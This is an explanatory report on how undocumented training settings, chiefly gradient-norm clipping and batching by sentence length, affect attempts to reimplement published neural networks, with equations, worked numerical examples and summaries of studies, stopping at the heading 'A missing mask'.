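# Undocumented training settings in neural network reimplementation: gradient-norm clipping and batching by sentence length

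## What reimplementing a neural model involves, and what papers leave out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. Researchers who publish a new network describe its design in a paper and give its score on a public test, which this report calls the reported accuracy, whatever the metric. Other people then rebuild the network from the paper to check the result, move it into different software, or compare it with their own work. Their version often scores lower. One possible cause is an undocumented setting, a choice that the original researchers made in training and did not state. Two such settings come up repeatedly in networks that process text. Gradient-norm clipping shrinks an update that is too large, and batching by length groups sentences of similar length during training. Neither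 is part of the design the paper presents, and each takes only a few lines of code.

### The training step

Training starts from random parameters and repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer draws a batch, a small group of training examples (128 sentences, say), and runs the network on it. A loss function turns the outputs into a single number that is high when the network is wrong. With $B$ examples in the batch and parameters $\theta$, the loss is

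$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on example $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$. The computer then calculates the gradient $g$, a list with one entry per parameter, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A move the opposite way lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move. This plain rule is stochastic gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales each entry of the gradient using a running record of earlier gradients. Whoever writes the training code chooses the hyperparameters, which include the update rule (the optimizer), the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data (epochs). The program periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and the authors later choose one to score.

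The distance the parameters move in a step is proportional to the length of $g$, so one unusually large gradient can move them far from where earlier steps had brought them. Since $g$ is an average over only the examples in the batch, grouping the same data differently produces different steps.

Much of the work on both settings concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, write the standard form as

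$$h_t=\mathrm{sigm}\left(W^{hx}x_t+W^{hh}h_{t-1}\right),$$

where $x_t$ represents the current word, $h_t$ is the new hidden state, the $W$ matrices hold parameters, and sigm squashes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The same matrix $W^{hh}$ acts at every word. To trace an error at the fiftieth word back to the first, the gradient calculation multiplies by that matrix some fifty times, and the result can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with an added memory cell and learned gates that control what enters the cell, what stays and what leaves. It mostly avoids the shrinking. The growth can still happen.

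Training programs use random numbers to set the initial parameters and to shuffle the data into batches. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so changing it changes both. Sutskever and colleagues trained five LSTMs that differed only in their initial parameters and batch order. On English-to-French translation, one of them alone scored 30.59 in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, while the five combined scored 34.81. The gain shows that the models did not all make the same mistakes. The spread of scores across seeds is called seed variation, and it may be the only reason a reimplemented model scores slightly below the reported accuracy. Readers often cannot tell how wide this spread is. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), an opinion piece with a survey of 85 language-processing articles, classifies more than half of them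 as using seeds in a risky way, such as fixing a single seed.

### Rerunning and reimplementing

Reimplementing a model means writing it and its training code anew from the paper, with or without consulting the original code, whereas a rerun executes the original authors' code again. Researchers have no settled terms for the two. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A result now counts as "reproduced" if an independent group obtained it with the original authors' artifacts, and as "replicated" if the group developed its own. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, instead classes reimplementation as "robust".

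A rerun checks that the released code and data yield the published number on someone else's machine. The code already contains any undocumented settings, so they cause no trouble in a rerun, and the rerun doesn't reveal them. It also doesn't catch mistakes in the code. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that using the same code and data makes the same result more likely, but the result may still be wrong. A reimplementation checks whether the written description is enough to get the result and whether the described method is what produces it. A match is therefore strong evidence of both. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because the reimplementation may have a bug, the paper may omit a setting, the seed may be unlucky, or the original number may be too high.

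*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, grouped by what had been released with them. The best success rate was 41% where code, data and trained parameters were all public, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself with the released code, and 15% where there was no code. These rates are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do, because the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini due to cost. The drop between groups is more informative, but the groups contain different papers. Also, in 38 of the 132 attempts without code, the agent wrote the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers, which is the agent's fault rather than the paper's. In another 76 of the 400 total runs, the agent followed the described procedure faithfully and still missed the target. The team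 could not tell whether the agents had erred or whether seeds and hardware explained the gap.

### What papers state and what they omit

Papers usually give the architecture (the kinds of layers and how they connect), the layer sizes and the optimizer. They report other details less consistently. *Show Your Work* (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers with modeling experiments from EMNLP 2018, a large language-processing conference. It found that 92% reported how they had split the data and 74% reported their best hyperparameters, but only 30% came with code and 10% gave the distribution of scores as well as the best one. Papers that listed their best hyperparameters may still have left out some settings, such as the clipping threshold.

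Clipping thresholds can easily go missing from a paper. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the text of 23 machine-learning papers gave the information needed to meet 8,921 reproduction requirements written by experts. The model judged that the text fully specified 45.4% of the requirements and partly specified another 50.2%. Missing hyperparameter values were the most common gap, at 26.2%. The model was highly confident in only 64% of its labels. Liu and colleagues also describe a class of "implementation tricks", which includes clipping thresholds and the order in which parts of a network start to learn. Authors put such details in footnotes and parentheses, if they give them at all, and Liu and colleagues rate them the hardest to recover from a paper.

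Similarly, an author can state the batch size, which looks like a complete description of the batching, but leave out how the program chose the sentences for each batch.

Authors state their choice of checkpoint even less often. Huang et al. (2024), in *Standardizing Your Training Process for Human Activity Recognition Models*, reviewed papers on recognizing people's movements from wearable sensors and found that 9% outlined how the final model was selected. Only 6% described early stopping, which ends training when the score on held-out data stops improving, and 81% did not describe how the learning rate changed over time. Reporting in this one subfield may be worse than average. A reader who keeps the last checkpoint will get a lower score than an author who kept the best of many, even with identical code up to that point. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, suggest that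 some results nobody else can reach may come from picking the best checkpoint out of several training attempts.

Some settings come from framework defaults, the values a software library uses when the author specifies none, so authors may not know that they made a choice. *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (2018), a report by people who rebuilt a language model and fell short of its reported accuracy, lists reliance on defaults first among the gaps it considers common in deep learning. Its example is initialization, the rule for drawing the starting parameters, which differs between libraries and can change from one version to the next. Clipping defaults also differ. The training program of Hugging Face, a company whose open-source library many language researchers use, limits the gradient norm to 1.0 by default, while the library documented in *Training configurations* sets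 no limit. If a paper doesn't mention clipping, two people could follow it exactly and still train differently.

Papers leave out such details partly because of page limits, and Hicsonmez and colleagues note that some implementation details commonly appear only in the code. But the code isn't always public, and they found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the large conferences they studied. Documentation had been improving before that. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of empirical papers that documented at least five of seven reproducibility items rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. Released code can also disagree with the text. In one case in *ReproBridge* (2026), the paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001 and the code uses 0.001.

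Papers probably leave out training settings as much by convention as for lack of space. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test under which a method's description is insufficient if two competent implementers could make materially different choices about the core method, with nothing to show which one the authors intended. The test does not require routine hyperparameters to be specified. Most authors seem to follow a similar rule, under which a clipping threshold or a sorting step counts as routine, though whether it should is an empirical question.

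### A paper that stated both

Sutskever and colleagues documented their training settings well. Their system uses one LSTM to read an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second to write the French translation from it. On a single page, they list the four layers of 1,000 cells, the range of the initial parameters (uniform between −0.08 and 0.08), the learning rate and its schedule, and the 7.5 epochs of training. They also report computing the length of the gradient for each batch and scaling the gradient back to length 5 whenever it exceeded 5. Most sentences have 20 or 30 words and a few have more than 100, so they explain that a random batch of 128 wastes much of its computation. Filling each batch with sentences of roughly equal length doubled the speed.

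The paper also specifies that the limit of 5 applies to the norm of the gradient after division by the 128 sentences in the batch. The loss sums the errors over all the words of a sentence, and the French sentences average 29 words (348 million words in 12 million sentences). A reader who averaged over words instead, as is common, would get gradients roughly 29 times smaller. The limit of 5 would then take effect far less often, and a learning rate of 0.7 would move the parameters much less.

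Suppose the sentences on clipping and batches had not been there. The reader would have built the same four-layer network, with the same optimizer and the same learning rate, and filled the gaps with habit or with whatever the software supplied. With today's Hugging Face trainer the result would look like this:

| Setting | Sutskever and colleagues | Hugging Face default |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on gradient norm | 5 | 1.0 |
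| Batch composition | sentences of roughly equal length | no grouping by length |
| Learning-rate schedule | constant for 5 epochs, then halved every half epoch | linear |
| Length of training | 7.5 epochs | 3 epochs |

Anyone who had read the paper would notice a mistake in the last two rows, such as the wrong number of epochs, but not one in the first two. A reader who wrote the training loop by hand would probably have set no limit on the gradient norm. With the limit, no single step can move the parameters further than 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Without it, a step can be any size, and at a learning rate as high as 0.7 one bad batch might undo days of training. The reader would likely lower the learning rate until training was stable, which would produce a different model and perhaps a worse one. Random batches would have halved the training speed, so the original run, which took about ten days on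 eight GPUs, would have taken closer to twenty. A reader on a fixed budget would have stopped early.

Sutskever and colleagues ran no ablation on gradient-norm clipping or batching by sentence length, so the paper doesn't show whether the translations would have been worse without them. An ablation is an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. They did run one on another small trick, reversing the order of the English input words, which raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. The scoring script also affects the BLEU score. The best competing system gets 37.0 with the script they used and 35.8 on the competition's own site.

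So a one-line change can change the result by nearly five points, and the choice of script can change it by more than one. Four kinds of evidence help show how often undocumented settings decide whether a rebuilt model reaches its reported accuracy, and how many points are lost. Theory explains how clipping and batch composition can alter training. Controlled experiments measure the size of the effect for one model and one dataset at a time. Reports from people who rebuilt a published model record which missing details they ran into, but rarely include a clean comparison. Counts over many papers give the rate of success and failure, but seldom the cause.

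## How gradient-norm clipping works and when its absence changes the result

Sutskever and colleagues needed a limit on the gradient norm because the gradients of an LSTM can still grow very large. This growth comes from the arithmetic of recurrent networks, which also indicates when leaving out the limit should change the result.

### Why gradients explode

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the gradient of a recurrent network as a sum over time. Let $L_t$ be the error at word $t$. The parameters influence $L_t$ through the hidden state at each word $k$ up to $t$, and each of those routes adds one term:

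$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta}=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor on the right is the immediate effect of the parameters on $h_k$, treating the state before it as a constant. The middle factor carries the error back from word $t$ to word $k$. Each step back multiplies by the recurrent matrix $W^{hh}$ and by $D_i$, a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the squashing function for every hidden unit at word $i$:

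$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}=D_t W^{hh}\,D_{t-1}W^{hh}\cdots D_{k+1}W^{hh}.$$

If $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W^{hh}$ can stretch a vector and $\gamma$ is the maximum slope of the squashing function, the whole product can stretch a vector by at most $(\gamma\|W\|)^{t-k}$. When $\gamma\|W\|$ is below 1, the contribution of distant words shrinks exponentially. Gradients can explode only when $\gamma\|W\|$ is above 1. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a sigmoid network needs $\|W\|$ above 4. A network that uses tanh, a similar curve with a maximum slope of 1, needs only $\|W\|$ above 1. Even then, gradients may not explode, because most slopes are below their maximum.

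A network with one unit, no input and no squashing function shows how abruptly the gradient can change. Its state after $t$ steps is $h_t=h_0w^t$, and the derivative with respect to the single weight is $t\,h_0w^{t-1}$. With $h_0=1$ and 50 steps, the derivative is about 0.29 at $w=0.9$ and about 5,300 at $w=1.1$. The second derivative, which measures curvature, is about 238,000 at $w=1.1$. The loss is therefore nearly flat around $w=0.9$ and steep around $w=1.1$.

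If the loss gradient on the wall is 5,300, a learning rate of 0.01 moves $w$ by 53, although all the useful values lie near 1. A short step from the wall lands back on the floor next to it, where training can continue. Pascanu and colleagues hypothesized that larger networks have similar walls, because the curvature tends to explode in the same directions as the gradient.

### The clipping rule

Their remedy is to keep the direction of the gradient and limit its length. With a threshold $c$,

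$$\text{if } \|g\|>c,\quad g\leftarrow \frac{c}{\|g\|}\,g,$$

where $\|g\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example above, a threshold of 5 cuts the step from 53 to 0.05. The rule takes one line of code between the gradient calculation and the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, places such a line in its sample training loop, with a threshold of 1.0.

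The gradient $g=(6,8)$ has norm 10, so norm clipping with a threshold of 5 halves both entries and gives $(3,4)$. Clipping by value at 5 caps each entry separately and gives $(5,5)$, which has norm 7.1 and points about 8 degrees away from the original gradient. In a model with a million parameters, clipping by value at 5 allows a gradient norm of up to 5,000.

Mikolov clipped gradients by value in his doctoral thesis, and Pascanu and colleagues later changed the method so that the update always keeps the direction of the batch's gradient. They found that the two versions behave similarly in practice, and their language models matched earlier ones that used Mikolov's version. They suggest choosing the threshold by looking at the average norm over many updates, and they found that training was not very sensitive to the exact value for a given task and model size. A paper that leaves out the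 exact threshold may therefore do less harm than one that doesn't mention clipping at all, as long as the reader's gradients are on the same scale as the author's.

### What "we clipped at 5" leaves open

Clipping thresholds reported in different papers are often not on the same scale. "Clipping at 5" may refer to the norm of the gradient or to its individual values, and even when a paper specifies the norm, three other choices affect the result.

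Clipping can use one norm over all parameters or a separate norm for each layer. The global norm is the usual choice, and *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) defines it as the square root of the sum of the squared norms of all parameter groups. If the threshold is 1 and a two-layer model has layer gradient norms of 0.3 and 10, global clipping divides both by about 10, which reduces the smaller one to 0.03. Layer-by-layer clipping leaves it at 0.3. In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022), a few normalization parameters in the first block dominated the total norm of a model pretrained on images, so each clipped step also shrank the updates to all other parameters.

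With gradient accumulation, the program splits a batch that doesn't fit in memory into micro-batches and combines their gradients before it updates the parameters. It can clip each micro-batch's gradient or only the combined gradient. Suppose two micro-batches produce the gradients $(30,40)$ and $(3,-4)$, and the threshold is again 5. Clipping each one first gives $(3,4)$ and $(3,-4)$, which average to $(3,0)$. Averaging first gives $(16.5,18)$, which clips to about $(3.4,3.7)$. The two updates point 47 degrees apart. Clipping each micro-batch limits how far one outlier can turn the update, and *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) builds a training method on that idea. If the program clips only the combined gradient, an outlier can still set the direction of the update, because clipping then limits only its size.

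A reader can easily overlook whether the loss was summed or averaged over the batch, but this choice changes the effect of a clipping threshold. Summing over a batch of 64 sentences makes the gradient 64 times as long as averaging does. If the averaged gradient has a norm of 0.2, a threshold of 5 leaves it unchanged. The summed gradient has a norm of 12.8, so the same threshold cuts it to 39% of its length. A reader who averages the loss would need a threshold of 5/64, or about 0.078, to reproduce the clipping of an author who summed it.

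Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without clipping, a gradient 64 times larger gives the same steps if the learning rate is divided by 64. A fixed clipping threshold breaks this equivalence. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) notes that it is unclear how to set a threshold that is insensitive to such rescaling, and proposes one that adjusts itself.

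Newer methods give the term "gradient clipping" more possible meanings. *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* (2026) treats each weight matrix's gradient as a matrix and clips its spectrum, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. *ZClip* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold with one that adapts during training.

### Why clipping can speed up training

Recurrent networks need a limit on the gradient norm because backpropagation through time multiplies many matrices together. Most language models today are not recurrent but are still trained with clipping. *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) offers a more general explanation based on smoothness, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.

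Standard theory assumes that the curvature never exceeds some constant $L$, and then a learning rate of about $1/L$ is safe everywhere. Even $x^3$ violates this assumption. Zhang and colleagues measured curvature while training an LSTM language model and found that it rose with the gradient norm, so they replaced the constant with

$$\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|\le L_0+L_1\|\nabla f(x)\|.$$

Under this condition the safe learning rate is roughly $1/(L_0+L_1\|g\|)$. With both constants equal to 1, it is about 0.001 where the gradient norm is 1,000 and about 0.9 where the norm is 0.1. An unclipped run with a fixed learning rate must use one that is safe in the steepest region it visits, which is far too small elsewhere. Clipping approximates the safe rate because it leaves the learning rate unchanged for short gradients and reduces the effective learning rate in proportion to $1/\|g\|$ for long ones.

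They proved how much this can matter. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the starting loss and a lower bound on the loss, and count the steps until the gradient norm falls to $\epsilon$. Clipped gradient descent on the full data needs at most

$$\frac{20L_0\Delta}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{20\max(1,L_1^2)\,\Delta}{L_0}$$

steps. With a fixed learning rate and no clipping, the worst case needs at least

$$\frac{L_1M\,(\Delta-5\epsilon/8)}{8\epsilon^2(\log M+1)}$$

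steps, where $M$ is the largest gradient norm at any point whose loss is no higher than at the start. Since $M$ has no upper limit, unclipped training can be arbitrarily slower. The constants matter, though. With $L_0=L_1=1$ and a small $\epsilon$, the two bounds cross only at $M\approx 1{,}300$, and below that the theorem doesn't prove any advantage. At $M$ of one million, the unclipped run needs at least 400 times as many steps. Clipping therefore helps most after a poor starting point, or wherever training passes through very steep regions.

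The experiments fit this account. The LSTM trained with a learning rate of 30 and a clipping threshold of 0.25, whereas the unclipped runs used a learning rate of 2. In standard training of an image classifier, curvature did not rise with the gradient norm, which may be why image researchers clip less often. But curvature did rise with the gradient norm when Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier with clipping and a larger learning rate. They suggest that clipping lets training pass through rough regions that an unclipped run must avoid.

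A published learning rate may therefore be usable only with clipping on, as is probably true of the 0.7 that Sutskever and colleagues used.

### Heavy-tailed noise and the bias of clipping

Zhang and colleagues' result for training on random batches assumes that a batch's gradient is never more than a fixed distance from the gradient over all the data. Real batches can break this assumption, because a few odd sentences can produce a huge gradient. Researchers call the noise heavy-tailed if extreme values are so common that its variance is infinite. The usual replacement for the variance bound is

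$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g-\nabla f(x)\|^p\le\sigma^p,\qquad 1<p\le 2,$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient over all the data. Smaller values of $p$ allow wilder noise, and $p=2$ is the ordinary case of finite variance. Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024), in *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, cite statistical tests that found $p$ below 2 in image classification, language models and reinforcement learning.

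Under heavy-tailed noise, the main benefit of clipping is fewer bad runs. Let $\delta$ be the chance that a run fails to reach the promised accuracy. Hübler and colleagues cite a proof that the guarantee for unclipped SGD must worsen at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, while the guarantee for clipped methods worsens only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Lowering the failure chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ by ten but only doubles the logarithm. Someone who reimplements a model usually trains it only once or a few times, so they could mistake the effect of missing clipping for seed variation.

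*Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) relaxes the assumptions further. It allows noise that grows with the gradient and assumes less about the noise's tails, with $\alpha$ in the role of $p$. For smooth convex problems (bowl-shaped losses without false minima), the error from the constant part of the noise falls as $K^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ over $K$ steps. Halving that error takes eight times as many steps at $\alpha=1.5$ and about four times as many as $\alpha$ approaches 2. Neural network losses are not convex, so these rates describe an easier problem than the one a reimplementer faces.

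Clipping can also bias the average gradient. Suppose training has reached the best value of a single parameter, where the true gradient is zero. Nine batches out of ten give a gradient of −1 and the tenth gives +9, so the average is zero and the parameter should not drift. Clipping at 3 turns the +9 into +3, so the average becomes −0.6 and the parameter drifts away from its best value. A threshold of 9 or more would remove the drift, and so would noise that is symmetric around zero.

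*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) quantifies this bias for noise with finite variance $\sigma^2$. Clipped SGD with threshold $c$ reduces the gradient norm to about $\min\{\sigma,\sigma^2/c\}$, and no learning rate, however small, can guarantee a smaller norm. Without noise, clipping only slows the early phase, when gradients are large. The 2026 work on weak tails found the same kind of limit for clipping thresholds set in advance.

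Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, showed that the error floor disappears when the noise vanishes wherever the true gradient does, as it would in a model large enough to fit every training example perfectly. Given a large enough batch, clipped SGD then converges about as fast as it would without noise. If some noise remains, they bound the leftover error by terms of order $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$ and $\sigma^2/(cB)$, so quadrupling the batch size $B$ halves the first and quarters the second. The condition suits image classifiers that reach zero training loss, such as those in their experiments, better than language-model pretraining, where the training text far exceeds what the model can fit and the loss stays well above zero.

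Hübler and colleagues point out that theoretical guarantees for heavy-tailed noise typically rely on large thresholds that grow during training, so clipping becomes rarer. Practitioners instead use small constants such as 0.25. When Hübler and colleagues trained LSTM language models on two datasets, with five seeds each, the share of clipped updates rose until every update was clipped. At that point the method is normalized SGD, and the gradient's length no longer affects the step. Their tuned run on the WikiText-2 dataset used a learning rate of 30 and a threshold of 0.15, so every clipped step had length 4.5. Normalized SGD without a threshold reached a similar training loss. Leaving clipping out of such a run would change the length of nearly every step.

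### Why clipping matters less under Adam

Most of this theory concerns SGD. Adam's rescaling uses two running averages, $M$ of the gradient and $V$ of its square:

$$M\leftarrow\beta_1M+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad V\leftarrow\beta_2V+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{V}+\varepsilon}.$$

(The formula omits a correction for the first steps.) If a program multiplies every gradient by the same number $k$, then $M$ grows by $k$ and $V$ by $k^2$. The factor cancels in Adam's update when $\varepsilon$, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is negligible. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves this and lists the exceptions: a factor that starts partway through the run, an $\varepsilon$ that is not negligible, and clipping that acts on only some steps. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) goes further and calls clipping the whole gradient before Adam "meaningless" because Adam normalizes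 the gradient.

Adam reduces the effect of an occasional gradient spike but doesn't remove it. Suppose one entry's gradient has long been steady at 1, with the common values $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, and a single batch gives 100. That step is 100 times the usual length under SGD but only 3.3 times under Adam, because $V$, the running average of squared gradients, also jumps. $V$ then falls so slowly that updates are still only a third of their normal size after fifty steps, and less than half after a thousand. With $\beta_2=0.95$, recovery takes about 200 steps. Clipping the spike to the gradient's normal length would prevent both the large step and the small updates that follow.

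Clipping the gradient also does not limit the size of Adam's step. *Adafactor* (2018), which introduced an optimizer related to Adam, notes that the update can exceed the threshold even when the gradient doesn't, and caps the update itself. *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers* (2023) clips the gradient only in the numerator of Adam's update, because clipping it in the denominator too could cancel the effect or even lengthen the update.

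In *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD* (2022), a small GPT-2 language model trained with Adam reached nearly the same score with and without a gradient-norm limit of 0.25, even though clipping changed the gradient on every batch. *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues, 2024) proves that Adam-type methods can converge badly when gradient noise is heavy-tailed, and that clipping fixes the problem. Its main guarantees cover simplified versions that use one scale for the whole gradient instead of one per entry. The two findings are compatible because the proof concerns rare bad runs, which a single comparison would probably miss.

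Omitting clipping matters much more with SGD. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), SGD came close to Adam on a language model only when it used two kinds of clipping together, which allowed a very large learning rate.

### How often the limit acts in current runs

Two language-model studies from late 2026 report almost the same training recipe but very different clipping. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026) compares architectures by training small Greek–English models, using the same seeds for each design. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes every step of training a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that others can check the work. Both studies used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

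| | Kirouane | Donaghy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on global gradient norm | 1 | 1 |
| $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| Tokens per update | 8,192 | 3.1 to 9.4 million |
| Median norm before clipping | 2.6 to 3.6 | 0.128 |
| Updates above the limit after warmup | 98.7 to 99.99% | 0.16% |

In Kirouane's 32 runs, clipping gradients to a norm of 1 cut a typical gradient to about a third of its length on almost every update. Kirouane notes that this need not change the updates much, because AdamW normalizes their size. Someone who left clipping out would probably get similar steps on ordinary batches. Gradient spikes are the exception, because clipping gives them the same norm as nearly every other batch before they enter AdamW's running averages. Kirouane flagged 4,089 updates, about one in 2,800, whose norm was more than five times the recent median, and the largest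 norm in any run was 385. Kirouane did no runs without clipping, and warns that finishing with clipping does not show that a run would be stable without it.

For Donaghy and colleagues, the same setting is a safeguard that rarely takes effect. They also skipped five updates whenever the norm exceeded 5, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. Leaving out only the limit would directly change fewer than 1% of the updates, but small differences would accumulate after the first spike.

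Batch size probably explains most of the difference. If a gradient's norm comes mainly from noise, it should fall with the square root of the batch size. For most of its run, OPEN-1B used 4.7 million tokens per update, 576 times as many as Kirouane, which predicts a norm 24 times smaller. Kirouane's median norms are 20 to 28 times the OPEN-1B median. The models and data differ, so the close match may be partly luck, but Kirouane also names the small batch as a possible cause of the high norms. Someone who rebuilt OPEN-1B on a single GPU with small batches and kept the limit at 1 would match the paper's clipping setting but might clip the gradient on nearly every update.

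How often gradients are clipped also depends on model size and optimizer. In the GPT-2 runs in *RMNP* (2026), larger models kept exceeding the limit until later in training than smaller ones did, and on one dataset the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW exceeded it on every step. With two other optimizers, the same model's clipping rate gradually fell. Typical norms also change within a run. *ZClip* shows that spikes persisted in a one-billion-parameter model with a fixed limit of 1.0 because the limit no longer matched the typical norm.

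### What theory can predict

In theory, omitting clipping should do the most harm with plain SGD, with a learning rate tuned under clipping, and with recurrent networks on long sequences. Small batches and batches of very long sentences add to the risk because both can produce unusually large gradients. The risk is lowest with Adam when clipping either almost never acts or scales the gradient by a similar factor at every step. To tell which case applies, a reader needs the threshold, the optimizer, the batch size and the typical gradient norm before clipping.

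Theory cannot predict how many points of accuracy a given model loses without clipping. The proofs give the number of steps until the gradient norm becomes small, usually for the worst function in a broad class. Their constants, such as $L_0$, $L_1$ and $\sigma$, are unknown for a real translation model, and Hübler and colleagues note that existing guarantees for clipping under heavy-tailed noise require knowing them to set the threshold. Even exact constants would not be enough, because two models with equally small gradients can differ by several BLEU points. Measuring the difference in accuracy requires training the same model with and without clipping and retuning the learning rate each time.

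## How batching by sentence length changes training

Sutskever and colleagues grouped sentences by length to speed up training, but grouping also changes which sentences share an update and how much each word counts in the loss. Either change can affect the finished model's accuracy, so someone who rebuilds the model without grouping may get different accuracy as well as a slower run. Grouping can also hide a missing mask, a programming error that random batches would expose.

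### Padding and masks

A graphics processor handles a batch as a rectangular grid, with one row per sentence and one column per word position. The program adds filler symbols, called padding, to the shorter sentences until every row is as long as the longest. If one batch holds four sentences of 5, 7, 30 and 50 words, the grid has 4 × 50 = 200 cells, of which 92 hold words and 108 (54%) hold padding. If the two short sentences go into one batch and the two long ones into another, the grids have 14 and 100 cells. Only 22 of those 114 cells (19%) hold padding, and the processor handles 43% fewer cells in total.

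Savings on real data can be about as large. Morishita, Oda and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study of Mini-Batch Creation Strategies for Neural Machine Translation*, timed one pass over two million English–Japanese sentence pairs. The pass took 8.1 hours with random batches and 4.3 hours with the fastest sorting method.

A mask marks which cells are padding, and training code needs it in two places, one of which is the loss. In *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, Neubig (2017) multiplies the loss at every padded position by zero. He pads with the end-of-sentence symbol, so without this step the program would count the end of a short sentence many times.

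The code also has to handle padding inside the model. A recurrent network that processes padding keeps changing its hidden state after the last real word, so the code has to freeze the state there or use the state from that word. In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, a calculation called attention represents each word by a weighted average over the words around it, so the code has to set the weight on padding to zero.

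Some programs avoid padding by cutting every sentence in a batch to the length of the shortest. How the program forms batches then determines how much of the text the model sees. A single batch of the four sentences would keep 4 × 5 = 20 of their 92 words, while the two grouped batches would keep 10 + 60 = 70. Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, tried this rule on recorded speech converted into sequences of discrete symbols. Random batches used 12.6% of the space available for training symbols, and grouped batches used 55.8%.

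### How programs form the batches

Most programs follow similar steps. Johansen, Hansen and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Characters and Hierarchical Encoding*, describe theirs in full:

1. At the start of each epoch, shuffle all the sentence pairs.
2. Sort them by the lengths of the source sentence and its translation. The sort is stable, which means that pairs of equal length stay in their shuffled order, so the exact batches vary from epoch to epoch.
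3. Go down the sorted list and add pairs to a batch until it reaches 50,000 characters, padding included. Then start the next batch.
4. Feed the finished batches to the model in random order.

Other programs use buckets, which are fixed ranges of length, and draw each batch from a single bucket. Some toolkits shuffle the data and then sort only within short runs of consecutive sentences. The resulting batches contain a little more padding but are closer to random.

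Translation programs also differ in what they sort by. Morishita and colleagues found four popular toolkits using three different rules, and timed each rule with 64 sentences per batch:

| Sorting rule | Hours per pass | Toolkits that used it |
|---|---|---|
| none (random batches) | 8.08 | |
| source length | 6.45 | OpenNMT |
| target length | 5.21 | Nematus, KNMT |
| source length, ties by target length | 4.35 | |
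| target length, ties by source length | 4.30 | lamtram |

Sorting by target length saves more time than sorting by source length because the most compute-intensive step, scoring every word in the vocabulary, happens at each position of the translation. If a paper says only that the authors sorted by length, a reader can't tell which row applies.

Batch size can be set as a number of sentences or a number of words. In the English–Japanese data, 64 sentences contained 2,055 target words on average. When sentences are sorted by length and each batch has 64 of them, a batch of 5-word sentences has 320 words and a batch of 50-word sentences has 3,200. When each batch has 2,055 words instead, it holds 411 of the 5-word sentences or about 41 of the 50-word sentences.

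### A missing mask

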